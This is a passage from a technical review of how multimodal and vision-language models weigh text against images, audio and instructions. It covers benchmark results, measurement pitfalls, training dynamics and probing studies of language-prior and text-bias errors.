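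Because $\sigma_v$ is the model's own error, a model that reads images badly is right to rely on the text. Its mistakes come from poor perception, and better weighting would not fix them, though the user would see the same wrong answer if poor weighting were the cause.

The distinction also applies to answers in words. A model asked the color of an ordinary banana in a photograph will output "yellow" whether or not it uses the photograph. That answer is correct, but it provides no evidence about dominance.

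A photograph of a purple banana is a more informative test than one of a yellow banana because the image conflicts with what the model expects. Suppose the model's training makes yellow 1,000 times as likely as purple before it uses the image. A clear photograph might favor purple by 100,000 to 1, which leaves odds of 100 to 1 for purple, so a model that still answers yellow is giving its expectations too much weight. A nearly colorless photograph might favor purple by only 10 to 1, which leaves odds of 100 to 1 for yellow, so yellow is the justified answer.

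### Language prior and text bias

A wrong "yellow" can come from text in two ways. The language prior is the answer that training on text makes likely before the model uses the image. Text bias is a tendency to favor text in the input, such as a caption, over the image or sound. Deleting a false caption removes the cause of a text-bias error but not the language prior.

If the caption also calls the banana yellow, the answer doesn't show which source the model used. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) solves this by giving each source its own answer. In one counting question, the typical answer is four, the question's wording implies six, and the image shows eight. An answer of four points to the language prior, six to text bias, and eight to the image.

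The benchmark has 300 items, each in two versions that swap which answer the image supports and which the text supports. Before the conflict test, a model must pass two checks on each item. It must answer correctly when image, text and common knowledge agree, and give the typical answer when it has neither the image nor the hint. The 11 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, passed both checks on 93.7% to 98.0% of items. Seven of them show the range of results.

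| Model | Followed the image | Followed the supplied text | Followed the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 13.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

All 11 models gave the answer that matched the prior more often than the one that matched the supplied text, and for ten of them the gap exceeded 10 percentage points. Within the Qwen3-VL family, text bias fell steadily as model size increased, while errors from the prior rose from the 2B to the 4B model and then fell.

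The language-prior figures are less reliable than they look, because the typical answer is option A in both checks and in both versions of the conflict test. Lu and colleagues swap only the letters of the image and text answers between versions. A model that always chose A would pass both checks on every item and score 100% for language prior, so a bias toward A would inflate the last column.

The checks also don't establish that a model can read the unusual image, because a model can answer correctly without using the image when image, text and common knowledge agree. If it then fails to count eight propellers and answers four from prior knowledge, the benchmark records a language-prior error, although relying on the prior is reasonable for a model that cannot read the picture. The text-bias column is more reliable, since its letter changes between versions.

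Lu and colleagues also calculated the shares from the probabilities that the models gave to the three options, instead of from their chosen answers, and most shares barely changed. For Qwen3.8-27B, however, the supplied text's share rose from 1.8% of chosen answers to 5.9% of the probability, so the text influenced that model somewhat more than its final answers showed.

### Removing or replacing an input

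The simplest way to measure modality dominance is to remove the image and see whether the answer changes. Models can often answer visual questions correctly without the image, and *When Language Overrules* (2025) describes this as a sign of heavy reliance on linguistic priors. But a correct answer without the image may mean only that the question didn't need one, as in the yellow banana example.

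Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *VMMU*, removed the images from a harder test of 2,548 Vietnamese multiple-choice questions with diagrams, charts, maps and traffic scenes. They judged that 92.74% of the questions required the image. Without the images, the average accuracy of five closed models from 2025 fell by 21.27 points to 51.47%, still about twice the chance level of 25.92%.

Much of the remainder came from using subject knowledge or ruling out implausible options. Gemini-3-Pro relied on these methods for 77.83% of its answers without an image. They are sensible ways to answer when the image is missing, and their use is weak evidence of how the model weighs an image when it has one.

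To measure dominance more directly, Dang, Vo and colleagues counted what they call sticky-prior errors, in which the model gives the same wrong answer with the image as it gave without it.

| Model | Sticky errors, share of all questions | Sticky errors, share of all errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.21% | 33.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 14.39% | 42.64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.18% | 41.90% |
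| o3 | 9.57% | 44.59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.54% | 47.16% |

On average, 41.95% of errors were sticky, which they take as a sign that the models effectively ignored the image in those cases. But if errors on a four-option question fell evenly among the three wrong answers, up to a third would match the no-image answer by chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate is at that level. The other four models' rates are higher, though wrong options are rarely equally plausible, which raises the chance level.

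A sticky error can also have a cause unrelated to the image. A model that has learned a traffic rule incorrectly may interpret the junction correctly and still choose the same wrong answer as before. The sticky share is therefore probably best treated as an upper limit on the share of errors caused by ignoring the image. Gemini-3-Pro has the highest share of sticky errors, but it makes the fewest sticky errors per question.

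Replacing the image instead of removing it preserves the input format. The X-ray test that LLaVA-Med-7B failed used this method. However, the replacement has to support a different answer, because even a model that reads X-rays well should give the same answer for two healthy chests.

In *MoGround* (September 2026), Zhou, Zhao and colleagues avoid most of these problems by checking where the evidence for each answer is. They used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write questions and then to filter them. They kept a question about an image only if the filtering model answered it correctly with the image alone and with the image and caption together, but failed with the caption alone. The filter discarded 74.5% of candidates. Two people then checked 250 of the remaining questions and found that about 97% met the standard.

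Each of seven open models then answered from the image alone, and the experimenters added the irrelevant caption to the questions it had got right. Such a caption should not affect the answer, so a change to a wrong answer is excess influence almost by definition. The share of answers that changed to wrong ones ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Where a model was nearly tied between answers, any alteration to the prompt would presumably change some of them, but replacing the caption with other text of the same length always lowered the rate, so the caption's content caused at least some of the changes.

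This is the cleanest of the measurements, but it shows only whether an irrelevant input can disturb a model. It doesn't show what the model does when two relevant inputs conflict.

### Putting inputs in conflict

In a conflict test, the image supports one answer, the text supports another, and the experimenter records which one the model gives. The largest such test in this report is the MC2 benchmark from *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,000 photographs with questions, each paired with a passage that fits the scene in general but contradicts the photograph on the point in question. AI models wrote the passages, and three people checked each one.

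Zhang and colleagues wanted to rule out poor perception, so they selected items that weak models could answer from either input alone. All the tested models scored over 95% with a single input. Each question offers two answers, and the model sees it twice with the order reversed. If its choice changes with the order, the item drops out. The vision ratio is the share of the remaining answers that follow the image:

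$$\text{vision ratio} = \frac{\text{answers that follow the image}}{\text{answers that follow the image or the text}}$$

In the February 2026 version of the study, which covers 20 open models and GPT-4o-mini, most models followed the text more often than the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a vision ratio of 13.4%. The Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families followed the image more often, and the ratio rose with model size in every family.

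A ratio below 50% shows a preference, which may or may not be excessive. If the passage and the photograph are equally reliable, the right response is a confidence of 0.50 in each answer, but a forced choice between two options can't record that. The procedure even discards the most likely sign of equal confidence, which is an answer that changes when the options are swapped. A ratio of 50% could come from a model that chooses at random, or from one that is certain of the text in half the cases and certain of the image in the rest.

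The preference is not very stable either. LLaVA-OneVision-7B followed the image 24.6% of the time on a sample of 100 MC2 questions. On VTK-Bench, it followed the image in 84% of the answers that matched either the image or the supplied text. MC2 supplies a passage written to make the wrong answer plausible, while VTK-Bench puts the misleading information in the question, which may explain much of the gap. Explicit instructions can also shift the preference. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to rely on the image, the share of its answers that followed the image rose from 15.3% to 32.3%.

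*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) offers a way to separate a model's bias from its ability. The researchers run the model on each input alone and use entropy to measure its uncertainty. They then give it conflicting inputs and find that it follows an input less often as its uncertainty about that input rises relative to its uncertainty about the other. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, a later version of the work presented at ICML 2026, calls the point where the model follows both inputs equally often its balance point.

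An unbiased model would have its balance point, where it follows each input half the time, where the two uncertainties are equal. If a model still follows the text half the time when the text is much more uncertain than the image, it has a bias toward text that its reading ability doesn't explain. But the uncertainties are the model's own, so a confident misreading of the image counts as strong visual evidence. The balance point therefore shows how a model weighs its confidence in one input against its confidence in the other, and this weighting is sensible only to the extent that those confidences are calibrated.

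### Shapley values and attention scores

Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, divides credit for an outcome among the inputs that contributed to it. It averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could arrive. With one image and one text, the image's share is

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac12\,[v(\text{image}) - v(\text{neither})] + \tfrac12\,[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{text})]$$

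where $v$ is the probability of the answer given those inputs.

Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.5 with neither input, 0.9 with the text alone and 0.1 with the image alone. Given both, it follows the text and stays at 0.9. The formula assigns 0.6 to the text and −0.2 to the image. By absolute value, the image gets a quarter of the credit, although adding it to the text changed nothing. The image's credit comes entirely from the comparison without the text, so the score partly conceals the text's complete dominance.

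A Shapley value can also suggest dominance where there is none. If the image is blank and the text alone gives 0.9, the text correctly gets all the credit. Zhang and colleagues object to both removal and Shapley values because these methods isolate the modalities, whereas real inputs arrive together.

Researchers can use attention scores to measure modality dominance without changing the input. In each layer of a language model, every token distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on, and researchers add up how much goes to image tokens and how much to text tokens. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), a test of omni-modal models, found that Qwen2.5-Omni (3B and 7B) and Phi-4 gave only 11% to 13% of their attention to audio and images. Nearly all the rest went to text and to the formatting tokens that surround a prompt.

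Such figures depend heavily on how the researcher calculates them. In *Diagnosing the Curse* (ICLR 2026), He, Liao and colleagues point out that the number of image tokens grows with the square of the image's width, which distorts any score based on average attention per token. Suppose 60 text tokens receive 60% of the attention and 64 image tokens receive 40%. Each text token then gets an average of 1.6 times as much attention as each image token. Doubling the image's width and height raises the count to 256 image tokens. If these still receive 40% of the attention in total, the ratio rises to 6.4. The model then appears to favour text much more strongly, even though it still divides its attention between text and image in the same way.

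He and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 to 896 pixels a side, a 64-fold increase in area, and found that standard scores falsely indicated extreme text dominance at high resolution. Their measure compares inputs with similar token counts and gives more weight to layers linked to correct answers. They report that it removes the drift in scores as resolution increases.

Even a corrected score measures where a model draws information from, not what decides its answer. A small attention weight on one image token can determine the answer. Earlier layers can also copy image information into text tokens, so later attention to those tokens counts as attention to text. In the C3PO results, Gemma-3n gave about 27% of its attention to audio and images, roughly double the share of the Qwen models, yet it answered only 18.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

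### A marker on a ruler

Few experiments measure both the weight a model gives each modality and the weight it should give. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measures both by presenting two cues to the same quantity that disagree slightly, a method borrowed from the study of human perception.

Six open vision-language models estimated the position of a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker at one of six levels of clarity, from a dot 3 pixels wide to an 80-pixel blur under heavy noise. A sentence gave the position at one of six levels of precision, from a value stated as exact to a range 0.5 wide.

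Each model first answered 200 questions per level with one cue alone, which measured its error for that cue. It then answered 250 questions for each of the 36 combinations, in which the two cues agreed or differed by 0.05 or 0.10. Fitting the answers to the two cue values showed how much weight the model put on the image, and the single-cue errors determined the ideal weight.

Xie and Alanwar calculated the ideal in two ways. The first uses the formula for $w^*$ above, which treats the sentence as a bell-shaped cue centred on the middle of its range. The second is stricter and rules out any value outside the range. With this method, if the sentence places the marker between 0.40 and 0.46 and a sharp image shows it at 0.50, the best estimate is about 0.46, the nearest value in that range.

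Each model's result is the slope of its weight on the image against the ideal weight across the 36 combinations. A slope of 1 means that the model's weight rises and falls as much as the ideal weight does, and a slope of 0 means that it stays the same however blurred the image is.

| Model | Slope, bell-shaped ideal | Slope, stricter ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
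| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models shifted weight in the right direction, so none of them ignores one input entirely. On the stricter measure, they shifted it by 11% to 82% of the ideal amount. A model could also respond correctly to blur but give the image too little weight throughout, which slopes alone would not show. The average weights on the image were 0.01 to 0.49, against ideals of 0.15 to 0.54, which suggests that some models did underweight the image.

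The individual answers look less like a blend of text and image than the averages do. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of answers exactly copied the middle of the range in the sentence. An average image weight of 0.3 can come from a model that copies the text seven times in ten and reads the image the other three. Copying is often right when the sentence gives an exact position, but only a sixth of the combinations included such a sentence. This pattern is worse for a monitor than a steady 0.3, because each answer comes almost entirely from one input and doesn't show that the two disagreed.

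Xie and Alanwar compare the copying to the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues described in *Words or Vision* (2025). Ten models in that study followed the text when it contradicted the image on vision tasks, and corrupted text sharply lowered their accuracy. Following the text on these tasks is better evidence of dominance than a low vision ratio in MC2, because the tasks were about what the image showed.

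The ruler experiment also showed the opposite fault. Given a sharp image and a sentence that gave the exact answer, Qwen3-VL-32B still put 0.70 of its weight on the image. Removing the ruler's markings made the image much harder to read, and five of the models then gave it an average weight of only 0.00 to 0.07. The ideal weight was also low, at 0.02 to 0.20, so most of that drop was justified.

The prompt had told the models to combine the two sources. Without that instruction, the slopes for the five models tested again ranged from 0.21 to 0.71, some slightly higher than before and one lower, so the instruction doesn't explain the partial weighting. A larger limitation is that estimating a position on a line is an unusual task. Researchers can compute the ideal weight for it, as they can for few everyday questions, and a model could plausibly handle captions quite differently.

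### Recolored objects

Xie and Alanwar also tested the language prior against the image, with the same six models. They took photographs of objects that have a usual color, such as bananas, stop signs and elephants, and recolored most of the objects to conflict with that usual color. They then removed the color from the whole photograph in steps. For each image, they asked the models two questions about the color of the item in a marked box. One question named the item, for example as a banana, and the other called it only an "object".

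On the undrained photographs, the models usually followed the image, reporting the altered color 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of the altered color by 0.04 to 0.09, a difference clearly above zero for five of the six models. For objects with no usual color, such as cups and umbrellas, naming either had no effect or slightly raised this probability, so the drop seems to come from the prior rather than the change in wording.

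That drop probably understates the effect of the prior. A purple banana is still shaped like a banana, so a model can recognize it and be biased toward answering "yellow" even when the question says "object". The comparison measures only the effect of the word, because any bias from the shape would affect both answers equally.

In five of the six models, the prior had more influence as the color faded. Naming the object reduced the probability of the altered color by a relative 6% to 12% on the clear photographs and 10% to 36% at the fourth level of fading. A model should rely more on the prior as the image fades, because a faded image is weaker evidence.

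The experiment shows that the prior influences the models' answers, but not whether it influences them too much, except on the clear photographs, where almost any shift towards yellow is too much. Xie and Alanwar tried to compare each model's answers with an ideal answer computed from its prior and its reading of the image. They dropped the comparison because the calculation was off by up to 0.32 even on objects with no usual color, where the prior should make no difference.

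These results look milder than those of VTK-Bench, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed its prior more often than the image. However, VTK-Bench uses different tasks, including counting, which models may do less reliably than naming colors, and its scoring counts any preference for option A as following the prior.

### The dominant input changes with the model and the task

Text is not always the dominant modality. MoGround includes a harder set of 4,757 questions, which pairs questions about pictures with irrelevant captions, and school reading-comprehension questions with irrelevant pictures. Adding the caption turned 2.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers to picture questions into wrong ones, while adding the picture did the same to 0.7% of its correct answers to reading questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the picture had the larger effect, at 8.8% compared with 5.3% for the caption. Of the seven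 models, the two from the Qwen2.5-VL family were more easily distracted by text, four were more easily distracted by images, and the difference for InternVL3-8B was too small to tell which distracted it more.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model is more easily distracted when it is answering from its weaker modality, with a correlation of 0.86 across the seven models. Seven is a small sample, and the two kinds of question are not equally hard. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 85% of the picture questions from the image alone but only 66% of the reading questions from the text alone, so text may look like its weaker modality partly because the reading questions are harder.

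In C3PO, the dominant input depended on the kind of question. The benchmark has about 3,400 questions that combine video, audio, images and text, built from 25 templates. Some templates spread the evidence over several inputs, and others make the inputs contradict each other. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, answered 73.17% correctly, compared with 88.64% for people.

Two of the conflict templates show how much models' scores depend on the way the sources are arranged. In one, a video shows the cause of an event while the narration confidently names a different cause. Ten models averaged 5.5%. In the other, the narration also conflicts with the video, but it includes a spoken disclaimer, for instance that a ruler on screen is only illustrative, and a still image resolves the conflict. The same models averaged 61.6%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the 56-point gap to the disclaimer and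 the third source.

The score of 5.5% seems to conflict with the attention results. A model that ignored audio would do well when the narration is false, since the video alone gives the right answer. The low score suggests that many models followed the narration, even though the models whose attention was measured paid little attention to sound. The comparison is indirect because the attention measurements left out video for lack of memory, but it is another reason not to equate attention with influence.

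Mukherjee and colleagues classify 86% to 95% of failures across the ten models as dominance, meaning that the model relied on one input and ignored the others. The design of the conflict questions accounts for part of that figure, because the misleading input contains a complete wrong answer, and a model that errs for any reason is likely to give it. The figure would be stronger evidence of dominance on questions that spread the relevant information across inputs, so that no single input contains a complete answer.

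Within a recording, the spoken words can also dominate the sound of the voice. Xie and Alanwar describe VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic clips in which the words contradict the voice, such as a young adult's voice saying "I am an elderly adult". Twelve audio language models chose the answer that matched the words 64% of the time, and their accuracy on the voice ranged from 6% to 31%.

Robot controllers show the reverse pattern, neglecting the language input. Xie and Alanwar gave OpenVLA-OFT, an open controller, an instruction for a different task from the one it would normally perform in a scene. When ten tasks shared one layout, so that only the instruction identified the right task, the controller followed the new instruction in 97% of trials. When each layout had always gone with a single task, it followed the new instruction in 0% to 1% of trials and did the layout's usual task instead.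 Under the same conditions, a second controller, π0.5, followed the instruction in 28% of trials, did the usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%.

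## Why one input comes to outweigh another

The robot controller OpenVLA-OFT followed a swapped instruction in almost every trial in one set of scenes and almost never in another. Its architecture was the same in both, so the difference must have come from training, and the training data is the first thing to examine.

### Questions that give away the answer

Researchers met this problem early in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about a photograph. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in a widely used VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because people could see the photograph while they wrote the questions, so they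 asked about a clock tower when there was one.

To weaken these patterns, Goyal and colleagues gave most questions a second photograph. Crowd workers picked it from 24 similar photographs so that the question would have a different answer. A model that uses only the question must get at least one of the two wrong. For 22% of questions, the workers found no suitable photograph, such as one of a banana that wasn't yellow, so some of the strongest patterns probably remained.

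The table gives the accuracy of a question-only model and three models that also used the image.

| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training of similar size, balanced test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| d-LSTM+n-I | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% |

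The drop on the balanced test is weaker evidence that the models had learned language biases than Goyal and colleagues suggest in treating it as confirmation. The image models lost 6.1 to 6.8 points and the question-only model lost 6.8, so the advantage from having the image stayed about the same. Even a model that weighed both inputs perfectly would lose accuracy when the question became less informative.

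The last column is better evidence. Balanced training raised the image models' scores by 1.6 to 1.9 points and the question-only model's score by only 0.1. The same architectures could therefore extract more information from the images than the original data had trained them to.

Balancing didn't remove the patterns entirely. "2" was still the answer to 27% of "how many" questions in the new training data, according to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019).

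Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged existing questions so that the common answers differed between training and test. The most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Every model they tested did much worse. The test is harsh because they kept each combination of question type and answer on one side of the split. A model that relied on the training frequencies was therefore using base rates that no longer held. In ordinary use, a base rate is often good evidence.

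### How one input wins during training

Biased data explains why a model can often answer from the question alone, but not why it would neglect an image that is just as informative as the text. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that this can happen in a simple network with two inputs. Each input has its own one-layer branch, the network adds the branches' features, and both branches train at the same time.

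For each class, they track a quantity $\Gamma$, which measures how closely the best-matching unit in a branch fits that class's feature. Early in training it grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on the data. Growth depends on at least the square of the current value, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Once the leading branch fits the class well, little error remains to drive further learning, and the other branch stays near its random starting level.

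As a toy example of the effect, suppose text and image each identify the right answer perfectly, and the model is fully trained when their strengths add up to 1. At each small training step, an input's strength grows in proportion to its square times the remaining error. Text starts at a strength of 0.20 and image at 0.10.

| Text strength | Image strength | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
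| 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |

By the end of training, the model makes no training errors but has learned very little from the image. If the model had trained on the image alone from the same start, the image would have reached 1. If the two inputs later conflict, the text outweighs the image by 0.84 to 0.16. A larger head start for the text increases the imbalance. If the image starts at 0.02 instead of 0.10, it finishes at 0.022.

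Balanced pairs of photographs supply cases in which the text alone leads the model to the wrong answer. These cases would keep the error above zero, and the part of the model that processes images would keep learning from them.

In the proof, the input with the stronger signal is more likely to win each class, but the random starting weights can still let the weaker input win some. This makes a jointly trained network worse than the best single-input network. The joint network's error rate is roughly the average of the two single-input error rates, weighted by how often each input wins. If text alone has an error rate of 2%, image alone has 10%, and text wins 70% of the classes, the joint network has an error rate of about 4.4%.

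Huang and colleagues also trained networks to classify items from images and text. The best single-input network beat the joint network, which used both. When they tested the joint network's image branch alone, it classified no items correctly in some classes, including "fabric" and "business".

The proof covers small networks that start from random weights, and Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude systems built on pretrained encoders. Most vision-language models use such encoders, so which input dominates in them probably depends less on luck and more on what each part learned beforehand.

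### Robot controllers and the painted tag

Xie and Alanwar tested how data and head starts interact in simulated robot tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In its Goal scenes, only the instruction shows which of ten tasks to do. In its Object scenes, the layout also shows the task. The Spatial scenes all have the same goal and differ only in where things start.

The earlier results for Goal and Object scenes came from controllers trained separately on each kind. A single OpenVLA-OFT controller trained on all of LIBERO behaved the same way.

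| Scenes | Followed a swapped instruction | Succeeded with an unreadable or empty instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 98% | 10% |
| Spatial | No valid swaps | 82–86% |
| Object | 0% | 100% |

The same trained model can therefore depend on the instruction in one scene and not in another, so it would be misleading to say that the model neglects language.

The likely reason is that the instruction adds nothing in the Object scenes once the controller has the image, so the controller can ignore it in training without doing worse. But redundancy in the training data doesn't always make a controller ignore an input completely. π0.5, the second controller in the study, succeeded in only 62% to 72% of trials in these scenes when the instruction was unreadable, so it still had some dependence on an input it didn't need. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the training recipe, although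 they compared only two families of controllers.

They then tried to produce neglect deliberately. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on demonstrations from the Goal scenes, after painting a colored square in the corner of every image from the main camera. Each of the ten tasks had its own color, so the image now identified the task too. They trained a second model the same way, but without the square.

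Making the instruction redundant was not enough to make the model trained with the square neglect it. The model followed swapped instructions in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the control. It had also barely learned what the square meant. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that matched the square in 7% to 8% of trials, compared with 3% to 6% for the control.

Xie and Alanwar explain this as a competition between inputs in which the instructions had a head start. The base model could already use instructions, and these were enough to fit the demonstrations, so learning to use the square could reduce the error only slightly. In the toy example, the square would be the input that starts at 0.02.

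Competition is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that the square may have been hard to learn even without it. The square covered only 1/64 of the image, random cropping trimmed it in some frames, and the fine-tuning method changes a model only in limited ways. Training a third model with the square and blank instructions would test this. If that model learned the square easily, competition would be the better explanation.

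The head-start account is also easy to fit to results after the fact. The layout dominated in the Object scenes, even though the controller's language pathway had been pretrained in that case too. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the vision encoder already represents layouts well, but they have no independent measure of which input had the larger head start.

### Does the model lose the image or override it?

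When a trained model calls a blue banana yellow, it might never have registered the blue, or it might have registered the blue and still given the usual color.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters internally represented the actual colors in 493 recolored images. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the color from a model's internal activity. The probes already had an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each model's layers, and above 0.99 halfway through. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to favor the actual color or the usual one. For these images, then, the color information was usually present even when the model failed to use it.

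They also converted the internal state at each layer into scores for the two color words. On average, the actual color began to score consistently higher between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. In the failures, the usual color scored higher at the last layer.

Some of those failures may have been correct answers. InternVL2's last-layer scores favored the actual color in 58% of cases, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that in a later test on 293 images from the same set, the model answered 83.6% correctly before any intervention. Unless the test images were much easier, the scores overstate how often the model failed.

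To test cause and effect, the researchers ran each model on a picture of a normal yellow banana and copied its internal state into a run on a picture of a blue one. This changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60% to 84% of cases, and most or all of the effect came from the image tokens. The result shows that the answer depends on image information in those tokens. It isn't evidence that a language prior overrides the image, because the copied information came from a picture of a yellow banana.

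Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, come closer to isolating an override. They showed five models a recolored object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what color it was or what color strawberries usually are. The models often answered both questions with the color in the picture. Their accuracy on the question about the usual color was only 17.7% to 55.7%, so here the image had too much influence.

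Lietzow and colleagues then searched for the parts of each model that produced the usual color. They found that 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were responsible. Most of these heads were in the second half of the layers. Switching them off changed 68% to 96% of correct "red" answers to "blue", but only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers changed when the question was about the picture. The image seems to supply the default answer, and the model needs these heads to replace it with stored knowledge. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also traces conflicts between images and stored knowledge to a small number of heads in the upper layers.

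The analysis included only images for which a model had answered both questions correctly, so it included no cases in which a model wrongly called a blue banana yellow. The same heads may well cause that error, and switching them off in those cases would test this directly.

The two studies also seem to disagree about the last token, where the model produces its answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed almost no answers by replacing only that token's state, while Lietzow and colleagues got large effects there. This is likely because the first study swapped the picture and the second swapped the question. Swapping the picture at the last token leaves the original picture in the image tokens, where later layers can still use it. Swapping the question changes which source the model should use, and the last token appears to carry that choice.

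### When the picture is more complicated

Color is easy to detect, so failures on harder images may have other causes. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a missing word in an image's caption. In one example, the image shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach," which on its own suggests volleyball.

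They divide the task into four stages. The model must detect that someone is playing soccer, connect soccer with the women, reject the claim that the women are playing volleyball, and fill in the blank. They test the first three stages with separate questions.

Fang and colleagues examined cases in which a model chose the wrong word without the image, comparing those it corrected after receiving the image with those in which it kept the wrong word. Across four models, accuracy was on average 9.8 points higher in the corrected cases at the first stage, 10.7 at the second and 33.7 at the third. Rejecting the misleading alternative seems to be the main difficulty.

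But part of that gap comes from the design. A model that has just filled in "volleyball" is likely to answer yes when asked whether the women are playing volleyball, because this is almost the same question. The right answer is also always yes in the first two stages and always no in the third, so a general tendency to answer yes would make the third stage look harder for both groups.

A pure override should appear as a wrong word at the final stage, after correct answers to all the earlier questions. This was uncommon even with very strong language priors, where models that passed the first three stages filled in the right word 89.9% to 95.6% of the time. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points higher with weaker priors, but the 7.8-point difference rests on only 43 weaker-prior cases, including one error. For these pictures, most errors probably arise before the final decision, when the model is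 identifying who is doing what.

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with simple logic puzzles. A model might receive the fact "Bob is curious" as text, speech or a diagram, along with a written rule that curious people are purple. Four models averaged 94.5% accuracy when all the facts were in text, but 70.3% when the useful fact was in one modality and irrelevant facts were in the others.

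The three models that Wang and colleagues examined further could identify the individual facts almost perfectly. Asking the models to list the facts before reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble recognizing facts and reasoning about them in one step. But listing the facts also converts speech and diagrams into text, the models' strongest modality, which may explain some of the improvement.

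### A bias in the early layers

Wang and colleagues also found a cause much earlier in the model. They could tell from attention patterns whether a fact was given as text, sound or image, and in Qwen2.5-Omni this signal was strongest in the first four layers of the language model. Making attention more even in those layers improved the model's reasoning, but the same change in middle or late layers had little effect.

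Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose in *MaLoRA* that such a bias may come from text pretraining. Attention compares a query from one token with a key from another and gives closer matches more weight. Text pretraining shapes the queries, so they may match text keys better than image keys. Because softmax turns score differences into ratios, a text key that scores one point higher than an image key gets about 2.7 times as much attention.

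Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of image and text keys in three vision-language models, where zero means the distributions are identical. In the first layer of the language model, the distance was 0.57 to 0.95, compared with 0.01 to 0.09 between random halves of the keys from the same modality.

The keys are clearly separated, but the evidence linking this separation to text bias is mostly correlational. Two groups of keys can be far apart and still match the queries equally well. Zheng and colleagues also trained models to bring the keys closer together, and these models matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all 14 benchmarks. But the training also added components for each modality, and higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less text bias.

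### Relative uncertainty and the balance point

A different approach is to predict which input a model will follow without explaining its internal workings. *When Modalities Conflict*, the study behind the balance point, compares the model's entropy with the text alone, $H_t$, and with the image alone, $H_v$:

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

The value runs from −2, when only the image leaves the model uncertain, to 2, when only the text does. If the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, the value is −1.

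The researchers varied the uncertainty of the picture and the text separately. They made pictures harder to interpret by shrinking or partly covering a colored shape, and text harder by replacing "the square is blue" with a clue, such as that the square is the same color as a morpho butterfly's wings.

All six models shifted towards whichever input became relatively more certain, but they differed in their balance point, the relative certainty at which they treated the two inputs equally. The Qwen models had balance points below zero, where the text is more certain than the image, so they preferred the image. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero, which indicates no preference or a preference for text.

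Counting how often a model follows the image can give a misleading measure of its preference for images. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because these particular pictures were easier for it. With uncertainty taken into account, Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for the image.

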